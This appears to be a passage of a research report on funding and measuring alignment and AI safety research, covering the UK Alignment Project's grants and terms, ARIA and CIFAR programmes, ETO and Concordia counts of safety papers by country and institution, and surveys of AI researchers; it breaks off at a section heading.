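Governments can also encourage research by rewarding companies that reach a spending target. In China, a firm that qualifies as a high-tech enterprise pays 15% tax on its profits instead of the usual 25%. One condition is a minimum level of spending on research and development (R&D). After a 2008 reform, this was 3% of sales for large firms, 4% for medium-sized firms and 6% for small ones.

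A medium-sized firm with sales of ¥100 million, profits of ¥10 million and R&D spending of ¥3.5 million would be ¥500,000 short of the threshold. If it reclassified ¥500,000 of office costs as research and met the other conditions, its tax bill would fall from ¥2.5 million to ¥1.5 million, even though it had done no more research.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to measure how firms responded to a tax cut that required them to spend a minimum share on R&D. If the threshold had no effect, the number of firms would change smoothly as the R&D share increased. A cluster of firms just above the threshold, with a gap just below it, shows that firms are responding to the incentive. The study therefore compares firms with an estimate of what the same population would have done without the threshold, rather than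 with a separate untreated group. Administrative costs help show which responses were real, because a firm that relabels office spending as research will report lower administrative costs. Chen and colleagues had already described this relabeling in a 2017 summary of the project.

Relabelling accounts for an estimated 24.2% of reported R&D. On this estimate, roughly three-quarters of the reported spending was real research, and the tax cut led to some additional research, but less than firms reported. The figure comes from fitting an economic model to the tax data, so it depends on the model's assumptions. The same model implies that doubling R&D would raise a firm's productivity by 9%.

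A safety target could go wrong in the same way. A company required to spend a set share of its budget on AI safety could count customer-data security or routine bug-fixing toward it. A university group could add the word "alignment" to a proposal it had already written. I expect the problem would be worse than it was for Chinese R&D, because accountants have had decades to agree on what counts as research, while AI researchers still disagree about what counts as alignment. Nobody has measured this, though, so the 24.2% figure is not a forecast for AI safety.

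Relabelling also complicates the comparison between countries. Theory predicts that alignment funding in a state-coordinated system will rise quickly once the government names safety as a goal. But a target also gives people a reason to relabel existing work, so funding could rise on paper while the research stays the same. Two useful checks are whether spending under a neighbouring heading falls at the same time, and whether the newly labelled projects employ different people or produce different papers. Academic systems need these checks too, since a research council's themed call for proposals gives applicants a similar reason to relabel.

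### Why AI could differ

Secrecy makes AI different from mouse genetics. DuPont restricted the use of its mice, but the papers describing them were public, so biologists knew the mice existed. An AI company can keep both a method and its results secret, and outsiders may never know to ask for them. Secrecy would also distort the results if the funding study were repeated for AI. If a budget cut led an alignment researcher to join a company, their published output might fall to zero even if they continued the same research. Counting papers would correctly show a loss of public knowledge but exaggerate the loss of safety work.

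The mouse study treats additional use as a benefit, which is reasonable for laboratory mice. AI safety research is often dual-use, meaning it is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so some of the newcomers may do harm. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good. A 30% rise in follow-on work would therefore be welcome for a method of detecting deception in models, but harder to interpret for a method of bypassing their safeguards.

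Computing costs could also weaken the effect of openness. Once the NIH agreements removed the licence, a laboratory could get a mouse for a small fee. Anyone can download open weights, but running and retraining a large model takes expensive chips. Opening a model might therefore mostly help groups that already have money, and increase the variety of research less than the agreements did in biology. Freedom to choose a topic also helps less if the researcher can't afford the experiment.

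The Alignment Project, whose 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, can also offer recipients dedicated cloud computing, according to UK AISI. An alignment researcher who loses a public grant like this may therefore lose their computing along with their salary. Companies are the obvious source of both, so a cut in public funding could push AI researchers towards private sponsors faster than it pushed the scientists in the American study.

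## Funding records for alignment research outside the companies

Grant records usually list the funder, the recipient and the sum, so they are the most direct evidence of who pays for alignment research outside companies. Most public funders do not treat alignment as a separate subject. Britain's Alignment Project does, and its organisers have published a lot about its applicants and terms, but it is hard to say how much of its money is British or how much is public.

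### From £15 million to £27 million

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The official notice, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, described a £15 million fund with backing from British and Canadian public bodies, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the previous year's spending on technical alignment and oversight by Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, at around $12 million. The new fund was worth about $20 million. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

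In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 grants and new partners who brought total funding to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. The other new partners included Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute, and several charities and investment funds. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* has figures for the applications and the shortlist, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* adds the number of countries that received grants.

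| Stage | Projects | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlist | 101 | Not given |
| Grants | 60 | 8 countries |

At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, but 59% of those shortlisted did. Reviewers therefore rejected most applications at the first stage, when they had only a short expression of interest from each applicant and, according to the published timetable, one week to review them all.

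The number of applications is some evidence that the field could absorb more money. If the 60 projects shared £27 million evenly, each would receive £450,000. At that rate, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more. But some of the 41 may not have been good enough to fund, and a large fund attracts people who relabel their existing work as alignment research.

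The average is uncertain. DIGIT, a trade publication, reported at the launch that support would include up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, as well as venture capital. If the £27 million includes these, the average cash grant is smaller. The government's press release also called the £27 million "available", whereas AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes it as already awarded.

In February, AISI and the government expected a second round to open in summer 2026. The project's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grants. This fits the prediction that funding can rise quickly when a government names safety as a goal, but it also shows how little researchers can rely on that funding continuing. A gap in funding could do lasting damage, as temporary cuts did to the scientists in the American funding study.

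### How AISI chose the projects

AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria that applicants first had to satisfy. The proposal had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and the team had to be capable of carrying it out. A strong score on one criterion could not make up for failure on another. AISI then gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", an expert who spent up to four weeks helping to improve the proposal. A separate panel judged the revised proposals. Sponsors could not sit on it because they might have favoured the projects they had helped to write.

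This arrangement falls between the academic and state-coordinated models. Researchers proposed the projects and experts judged them, as they would for a research council. But AISI, a government institute, also published a list of priority areas and worked on the proposals before the final decisions. It would consider ideas outside its list, and it stated no preference between theory and experiment.

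The three winning projects that AISI described in detail are far from commercial products. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They are asking, for example, what a system should remember about its users and what it should deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. A standard optimiser can reach many possible solutions, and it is hard to predict which. The solutions their optimiser reaches follow a known probability distribution, which might make it possible to steer training towards safer results.

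The third project belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its system has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little capacity as possible for pursuing goals.

Theory predicted that governments and charities would fund most research of this kind, and OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution is a partial exception. OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its own staff are best placed to do work that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing, but have no advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wanted outsiders to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stop working. That is a good reason for a company to fund research far from its own work, but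 the sum is small for OpenAI and is weak evidence of how much companies in general would fund.

### Conditions on the money

AISI pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. Most projects run from six months to two years, with one year as the default. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a guide for applicants, recommends only four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly. If a team cannot finish and has no valid reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. The agreement ends if the researcher moves to another university.

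These terms are almost the opposite of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long, flexible appointments. If that freedom was part of the reason for its investigators' success, AISI's short grants may discourage the riskiest ideas. The effect depends heavily on how AISI writes the milestones, because a team whose method fails can still meet a target of running an experiment, but not one of producing a working method. Late payment is also harder on a small non-profit than on a university with reserves, although AISI may pay one instalment early in exceptional cases.

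Short grants have some merit in a field that changes so fast, because a four-month project can test a current model before its developer replaces it. They are much less suitable for training new researchers, and the guide rules out paying for a full four-year PhD.

Recipients own any intellectual property they create but must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This makes it harder for a university or start-up to restrict access to a useful safety method, as DuPont did with its engineered mice. The companies in the coalition could also benefit if the project passed the licence on to them.

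Research with public backing may still go unpublished. According to the guide, funders will settle any restrictions case by case, and applicants should check the requirements before releasing their results. Standard grant rules generally apply to academics and non-profits. For-profit companies may instead receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business, and their investors may want to protect commercial information. The funding total therefore combines grants with investments that could earn a return, and two projects in the same programme could have different rules on openness. This supports the prediction that disclosure rules are a better guide to publication than the source of the money.

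Every recipient must also submit a final report on its findings. AISI could learn from these reports which methods failed, even if nobody writes a paper about the failures. Publishing the reports would help make up for the shortage of papers on negative results.

### Company money and independence

OpenAI supplied about 21% of the £27 million, enough to fund roughly 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant size. The companies' combined share must be higher, because Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed. It matters whether these companies can influence the research, because some of it could criticise their models or show that their safety methods do not work.

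OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process and only allows the project to fund more proposals that reviewers have already approved. The dates support this for the first round. Applications closed in September 2025, AISI planned to make decisions in November, and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. A charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant.

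The reply is less reassuring about future rounds, because OpenAI would be a known funder from the start, as Anthropic and Amazon were in the first round, and under AISI's rules each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". This need not give a company a veto, since if OpenAI declined to pay for a study of flaws in its models, another member of the coalition could pay instead. A company would have real power over the selection only if the others were reluctant to fund a project without it, or if the public money ran out first.

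The project's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board and heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon; Sydney Levine, a scientist at Google DeepMind; and Bengio, whose organisation LawZero received a grant. These connections are not evidence that any of them influenced a decision. A selection board, not the advisory board, makes the final choice, and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. The field is so small that excluding everyone with a connection would exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

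A subtler danger is that researchers will avoid awkward topics without anyone asking them to. Someone who hopes for another grant, early access to a model or a job at OpenAI has a reason to soften their criticism. Grant records cannot show this, but a later study could test whether projects partly funded by companies report faults in those companies' models as readily as similar projects funded only by governments or charities.

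The pooled fund looks much safer than the direct corporate contracts in the American study, and a purely public fund of £27 million would be safer still. But the practical alternative in 2026 may have been a smaller fund with about a dozen fewer projects, a real loss to weigh against a risk that nobody has measured.

### Other programmes in Britain and Canada

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency that backs ambitious and risky research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. ARIA also does more to direct the work than the Alignment Project does. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the agency asked its first group of theorists to create a shared mathematical language for other teams to use.

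In the original method, researchers write a "world model", a mathematical description of how a system such as a power grid behaves, and a specification of what must not go wrong. An AI system then produces a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller will meet the specification if the world model is accurate. Checking the proof is much easier than finding it, so engineers would not have to trust the AI. They would still have to trust the world model, because the proof would be of little use if the model described the grid badly.

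A researcher could reasonably count all, some or none of the £59 million as funding for alignment research. The work could limit the damage from an AI system with the wrong aims, but it does not try to change those aims. ARIA now describes the goal as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, and its open funding call is for cybersecurity. Several early theory projects, including Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, have closed, while others are still active.

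AISI has two smaller schemes with the same difficulty. Its Challenge Fund offers between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, according to AISI's *Grants*. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the grant, which should discourage relabelling if reviewers can tell what would have happened anyway. The other scheme awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000, or at most £4 million in total. Its projects study how to protect hospitals, financial markets and other systems that use AI, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. They are safety research, but few people would call them alignment research.

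Canada pays for part of the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research organisation supported by governments and private donors. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that will each receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, plus computing and expert advice. The first year costs C$660,000, so the rest of CIFAR's C$1 million commitment would cover a second year for only two of the four projects unless CIFAR adds more.

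One of the projects, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, addresses failures too rare to find by ordinary testing. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, 10,000 test requests have about a 1% chance of triggering it. Jiang will adapt statistical methods that other fields use to estimate the probability of rare events. The result would be useful to every developer, which strengthens the case for public funding.

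Canada's contribution is worth a little over £500,000, about 2% of the total. The decisions by Canada and Australia to join are consistent with the theoretical prediction that countries with few AI laboratories would rely on joint funding. But Canada also pays for safety research on its own. CIFAR's safety programme has 16 projects, only four of which belong to the Alignment Project. The other 12 include the ten in Brooks (2025), *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Some of the 12 cover much broader subjects, such as a research network on linguistic inequality.

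### The United States and China

The United States and China have the most large AI developers, so by the public-good argument their governments should have the strongest reasons to pay for shared safety research. Neither government backs the Alignment Project. This is weak evidence against the argument, since either could be spending more at home.

American records show more support in principle than identifiable funding. According to Transformer, the White House called for funding like that of the Alignment Project a week before Britain launched it. A year later, officials left AI safety off the Genesis Mission's list of challenges. The National Science Foundation did open a dedicated programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023 with $20 million. Some of that money came from Open Philanthropy, so Britain is not alone in co-funding such research with private donors. Any new American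 grants come under the 2025 executive order on peer review, so funding for a safety proposal that scientists rate highly may now depend more on whether officials share the scientists' priorities.

China's main funder of basic research, the National Natural Science Foundation, funds AI projects through broad calls for proposals. One call in early 2026 covered AI for scientific discovery in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) described the individual grants as relatively modest but part of a systematic national effort. Using AI to study fusion is not safety research, though a project on making the AI reliable might qualify. Identifying such projects would require reading the project descriptions, as with UKRI's grants in Britain.

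EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received ¥151 billion in donations in 2023, of which ¥14.6 billion went to scientific research. The estimate does not show how much of the research money went to AI safety. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

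Corvino was writing about people outside established institutions, and most of China's main safety research groups are in universities. A professor can study alignment on a university salary and a general computer science grant without appearing in any safety budget. Corvino's remark is therefore better evidence about who can do the research than about how much China spends on it. It suggests that a Chinese researcher with an unusual idea has few other places to seek support if a university is not interested. Foreign charities cannot easily help, because Chinese law requires them to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner and its bank account.

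### Why a simple ratio misleads

Dividing the Alignment Project's £27 million by the £1.58 billion UKRI plans to spend on AI gives 1.7%. This is only a rough estimate of the share of Britain's public AI research money that goes to alignment, because small, defensible changes to the calculation produce quite different answers.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| £27 million ÷ £1.58 billion | 1.7% |
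| Leave out OpenAI's £5.6 million | 1.4% |
| Add ARIA's £59 million | 5.4% |
| Use one year of UKRI's AI budget, £395 million | 6.8% |

The last change has the largest effect. UKRI's figure covers four years, while a typical Alignment Project grant lasts about one. The periods also differ because AISI announced its grants before UKRI's new four-year budget began. Spreading UKRI's money evenly over the four years gives a fairer but still approximate comparison.

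None of the four results is a true share, because most of the money in the top number is not part of the bottom one. AISI's contribution comes from its government department, ARIA has a separate budget, and companies, charities and foreign governments supplied much of the rest. UKRI also backs the Alignment Project, so a little of its money might appear in both numbers. The £1.58 billion may also include alignment research that UKRI does not label as such, and adding that to the top number would raise every result in the table.

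Comparisons with private spending are more dramatic but not much more useful. DIGIT called £27 million "a rounding error" next to the money going into AI development. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the fund is worth about $36 million, or $1 for every $8,000 of US private AI investment in 2025. But most of the private money pays for things like data centres and staff, which a mathematician working on alignment may not need. Comparing the fund with what companies spend on their own alignment teams would be more informative, but grant records do not include that spending.

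### Comparing countries

These records are too uneven to rank countries by alignment spending. Britain would rank well above China partly because AISI put the word "alignment" in the name of its programme. China's figure is missing, and treating it as zero would make China rank low by assumption.

International grants are also hard to assign to one country. The four Canadian projects belong to a British-led programme, receive Canadian money and take place in Canada, so adding British and Canadian totals could count them twice. If a laboratory in Singapore won £500,000 from the Alignment Project, the award might count as British spending but would fund research in Singapore. A French group might hold a national grant and a European Union grant for the same work, so French records alone would understate its funding. A fair comparison would need one table by the country that pays and another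 by the country where the work is done.

Comparing the terms of individual programmes is much safer, because the differences do not depend on anyone's definition of alignment. The published rules show that AISI pays in arrears for short projects and mostly waits for researchers to propose ideas, while ARIA sets a common technical goal for its teams. Both programmes are British and publicly run, so national labels explain little about how a programme funds research.

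To compare funding between countries, researchers would need to choose a single year, read every relevant project description and apply the same definition of alignment throughout. Two people should classify the projects separately, because their disagreements would show how much the totals depend on judgement. Researchers should also count cash separately from computing credits and investments, and company money separately from public money. Funders could save them much of this work by publishing these details for each grant, along with any restrictions on releasing the results.

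## Counts of published safety papers by country and institution

Papers are easier to compare across countries than grants because most list their authors' institutions, but someone still has to decide which papers are about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has made one of the most systematic counts. ETO uses software to sort the papers because there are too many to read.

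### How ETO finds safety papers

ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes robustness, testing, bias and methods of explaining a model's decisions as well as alignment, but leaves out most research on privacy and much of the work on public policy. A paper on cameras that misread road signs in fog would count the same as one on chatbots that deceive their users.

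According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each one as safety research or not. Other researchers independently labeled 256 of the same articles, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, most based on keywords or dates, and used them to train a statistical model that sorts the remaining papers.

In ETO's test, 73.1% of the articles the model labelled as safety research were safety research, and the model found 79.8% of all the safety articles. At those rates, a count of 1,000 papers includes about 269 that aren't safety research and misses about 185 that are. These errors partly cancel out, so the total is about 9% too high.

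Two counting rules in ETO's *Documentation* for the published figures also affect each country's total. A paper counts once for every country where at least one author works, so a paper by nine people in Beijing and one in Boston adds one to the totals for both China and the United States. Only papers with an English title or abstract count, because Chinese policies have made it hard for ETO to get Chinese-language data.

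### The United States and China

For 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 11,829 safety papers with an author at an American institution, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one, or 12%. Among the most-cited 10% of each year's safety papers, 1,643 had an author at an American institution and 916 had one at a Chinese institution. The Chinese count was 57% of the American count for all safety papers and 56% for the highly cited ones.

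Because the two ratios are close, Chinese safety papers must have reached the top tenth by citations almost as often as American ones (13.5% against 13.9%). This is decent evidence that China's total does not consist mostly of unread papers. It is weaker evidence of equal quality, since citations also depend on the topic's popularity and the laboratory's reputation. American safety papers had more citations on average, 48 against 36.

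The ratio of 0.57 covers six years in which Chinese output grew much faster than American output. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese output grew by 365% and American output by 66%. If each had grown at a steady rate, China would have published about 0.3 papers for every American one in 2019 and about 0.85 in 2024. Actual growth was uneven, and databases are slow to add recent papers, but the six-year ratio probably understates China's output relative to America's in 2024.

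Comparing different editions of the data is riskier. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, credited American institutions with 30% of about 45,000 safety papers, or roughly 13,500. The American total for the newer period is about 1,700 lower, even though that period replaces 2018 with 2024, when far more safety papers came out than in 2018. Presumably ETO revised the underlying data.

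The choice of subject matters even more. ETO counts research on bias in AI as part of safety, but the ranking for that research alone is very different. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 389 papers on bias with American authors, 79 with British authors and 60 with Chinese authors, or about 0.15 Chinese papers for every American one. China's output relative to America's must therefore be much higher in some other parts of the field, and a single total for "safety" conceals this.

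### Does state coordination lower safety output?

China publishes far more AI research than the United States, so safety papers make up a much smaller share of its total. The table divides the safety counts by ETO's counts of all AI papers, for the nine countries in both of ETO's top-ten lists. The last column shows how many times larger the safety share was in 2024 than in 2019.

| Country | Safety papers | All AI papers | Safety share | Growth in share |
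|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | ×1.2 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | ×1.7 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | ×1.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | ×1.5 |
| France | 1,159 | 40,424 | 2.9% | ×1.9 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 42,216 | 2.5% | ×1.6 |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | ×2.0 |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | ×2.1 |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | ×5.1 |

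China comes closest to the state-coordinated model, and its safety share is a third of that of the United States. This seems at first to support the claim that state coordination lowers safety output.

Missing Chinese-language papers are unlikely to explain the gap. If Chinese researchers published as many AI papers only in Chinese as ETO found in English, about 7.6% of those extra papers would have to be about safety for China to match the American share. That rate is five times the one in China's English-language papers.

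The classifier's mistakes may even overstate China's safety research. Some other AI papers are wrongly labeled as safety research, and China has the most of these other papers. If the classifier made this mistake at the same rate everywhere, it would account for about 3,800 of China's safety papers and 2,100 of America's. Removing them would cut China's share to 0.6% and America's to 3.7%. The actual error rate probably varies, since the classifier is more likely to mislabel papers on borderline subjects, but there is little reason to think these errors created the gap.

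The gap is probably real, but state coordination is a poor explanation for it. Japan and India have similarly low shares, and neither steers AI research through national plans as much as China does. France has a state AI plan and nearly double China's share. China's share doubled in five years, as one might expect where a government can change priorities quickly, but Japan's also doubled, and India's rose fivefold. Most of the countries that started low have been catching up.

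Safety can also make up a low share of a country's AI research because the country publishes so much on other topics. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that Chinese researchers concentrate more than Americans on robotics and especially computer vision. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, describes a Chinese national strategy that explicitly prioritized academic output. Even when he splits the credit for each paper between its authors' countries, he puts China's share of the world's AI papers in 2025 at nearly 36%, about three times the American share.

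If this strategy produced 200,000 extra papers on other subjects and had no effect on safety research, China's safety share would have been 2.6% without those papers, about the same as Italy's. State coordination would then have lowered the share without preventing any safety papers. Someone worried about the balance between safety and capabilities might still object, but that is a different complaint from saying that the state suppresses safety research.

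The gap between the United States and China is smaller among similar institutions. Safety accounts for 7.5% of the AI papers from the six American companies in ETO's top ten for safety, and 4.1% of those from the three Chinese companies (Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). The American share is a little less than twice the Chinese share, compared with three times for the countries as a whole. Shares also vary widely within China. Tsinghua University's is 4.1%, close to the American average, while that of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, is 1.9%. National policy alone can't explain that difference, though the two institutions also work on different subjects.

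### The leading organisations

Seven of the top ten institutions in ETO's ranking by number of safety papers are universities. Carnegie Mellon is first with 646 papers, and Tsinghua is second with 588. The other five universities are MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Georgia Tech and the Technical University of Munich. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is third with 494, and the remaining two institutions are companies, Google with 363 and Microsoft with 326.

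The order changes for highly cited papers, with Tsinghua leading at 145, ahead of Carnegie Mellon with 126 and Google with 119. About a third of Google's safety papers are highly cited, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore also enters the top ten institutions. Singapore as a whole has 165 highly cited safety papers, although its total output of safety papers is too small to place it among the top ten countries. This means that at least 18% of its safety papers are highly cited, a higher rate than in the United States. A country with a national AI programme can evidently produce influential safety research, but these counts provide little evidence about whether the programme is responsible.

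### Universities and companies

ETO's rankings favour large institutions, so they can't show whether universities or companies give more of their attention to safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared six American universities with five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) from January 2020 to March 2025, and used a keyword search and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability.

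The main figures weight each paper by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. Without this weighting, a company with one author on a twenty-author university paper would get credit for the whole paper. Weighting cuts the universities' count of safety papers from 795 to 438 and the companies' from 383 to 255.

By these weighted counts, safety papers make up about 12% of generative AI papers from universities and 17% of those from companies. Without weighting, the shares are 11.5% and 15%, so companies have the higher share either way. The study compares the weighted counts with 3,140 academic and 1,272 corporate papers on "all generative AI", which would give shares of 14% and 20%, but those totals seem to leave out the safety papers. Adding them back gives 3,578 and 1,527, exactly the totals that Strauss and colleagues report elsewhere.

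The choice of institutions could change this result. Anthropic and OpenAI are known for safety research, and together they account for 126 of the 1,527 weighted corporate papers. If more than about two-thirds of those 126 were about safety, leaving out the two firms would put the remaining companies' safety share below that of the universities. The six universities are also among the strongest in AI, and a wider selection of universities might have a higher or lower share. ETO's data show a similar pattern, though, with a 7.5% share for its six American companies compared with 4.5% for the United States as a whole.

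A higher safety share doesn't show that companies do more safety research for every pound they spend, because the share also depends on how much other research they publish. If a company publishes 200 papers, 20 of them on safety, its safety share is 10%. If it starts keeping 100 of the other papers secret, the share doubles to 20% with no extra safety work. There are signs that companies have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, and suggest that it may be holding back research for competitive reasons. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, so some of the fall may come from delays in the database.

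For the same reason, these shares cannot be used to test the prediction that universities publish more of their safety results than companies do. That would require knowing how many results each group left unpublished.

The study is more useful for comparing what companies and universities work on. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities dominated research on ethics and bias. After weighting, universities had 53 papers on misinformation and 53 on medical uses, compared with 8 and 9 from companies. Universities published only 2.3 times as many papers overall, so their lead in these areas is much larger than their total output would explain. This fits the theory that companies pay for safety research that improves their products and leave much of the rest to others. But only 6% of the academic papers and 4% of the corporate ones dealt with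 any of the eight risk areas that Strauss and colleagues searched for, which also included copyright, finance and persuasion.

### A narrower count for China

Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, counts only papers that are about frontier AI (mostly large general-purpose models) and to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. Limiting the count to frontier AI excludes many safety papers on smaller models, but brings it closer to what most people mean by alignment research.

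*The State of AI Safety in China*, which Concordia published in spring 2024, found nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that. At the more recent rate, China would produce about 180 a year. If China's output in ETO's data grew steadily, it reached about 2,100 safety papers in 2024, so fewer than one in ten would meet Concordia's definition.

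Concordia AI released a new edition in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. It counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, EconoTimes reports. A conference deadline or other one-month anomaly is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 to 57 in about two years. Of the 28 key research groups in the new edition, 20 are at universities. State-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about a tenth of the papers. University groups therefore seem to do most of the published work on frontier safety even in China, the country closest to the state-coordinated model.

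The number of groups is a less reliable measure of growth than the number of papers. Concordia's list shrank from 13 groups in 2023 to 11 in 2024 because Concordia had tightened its criteria, even though more groups were taking an interest in safety. In 2024, a group needed a senior researcher with at least three frontier safety papers to be listed. The later rise to 28 could partly reflect another change in the criteria.

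Some research is also hard to assign to one country. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists a team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but notes that researchers based in the United States did the relevant work. It also lists Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. The usual Chinese term for AI safety also covers AI security, so two people could reasonably disagree about whether a paper belongs in the count.

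### Work that paper counts miss

Paper counts miss unpublished military research and any safety tests that companies run privately. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) raises the possibility that Chinese developers run such tests. ETO says it cannot know how much hidden research exists or how it would change the figures.

The counts also miss some public work. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website, and Strauss and colleagues had to collect its papers there because they found none in OpenAlex, the large open database that supplied most of their data and is also one of ETO's sources. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among ETO's top ten companies for safety papers, but Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and household appliances, is eighth with 93. Bosch's rank is reasonable because ETO's definition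 of safety includes the reliability of any AI system, but the ranking would be a poor guide to who is working on the alignment of the most advanced models.

Citations give some idea of a paper's importance, but a few papers can dominate an institution's total. By Strauss and colleagues' count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. But their data appear to omit an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research, 17,709, by nearly three-quarters.

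Citations come from other researchers, and a developer can use a method without citing anyone. A chatbot's safety depends partly on filters around the model that block dangerous requests and replies. Companies rely on these filters every day, but Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection.

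## Surveys of AI researchers on safety and publication

While paper counts show what researchers published, surveys can show their views on issues such as how much safety research there should be, what developers should share, and who should be in charge.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran an early survey on publication and trust. In 2019 they contacted 2,652 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 took part, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A strong majority thought institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook.

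These answers don't clearly favour either the state-coordinated or the academic model, since someone can distrust an army and still trust a science ministry. Respondents also distinguished between companies, ranking Facebook below most other Western ones. That ranking may be out of date, because Facebook, now Meta, has released open-weight models that many researchers use.

### More safety research, but from whom?

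Grace and colleagues, several of them at the research group AI Impacts, ran a larger survey in October 2023. They received replies from 2,778 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal. Among other questions, they asked how much more or less society should prioritise AI safety research than it does now. They defined this as research that mainly aims to reduce risks rather than improve what AI can do.

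In 2023, 70% of the AI researchers surveyed wanted safety research to have more priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016, so that figure could be off by about 8 percentage points by chance. The rise since 2016 is much too large to be due to chance, but the two-point rise since 2022 could be.

The question leaves out who should pay. It also measures the gap between how much effort respondents want to go to safety and how much they think already does. A researcher who thinks safety gets 1% of the effort and wants 2% gives the same answer as one who thinks it gets 20% and wants 30%.

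Grace and colleagues described to respondents an alignment problem that worries the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an advanced AI system carries out a request to the letter even when the person meant something else. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

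Researchers can want more safety research without wanting slower progress. About 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster. Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind a rival should not have kept them from choosing "slower".

These views may have changed since. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. Fourteen months later, respondents to the 2023 survey put that date at 2047.

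### The biggest worry

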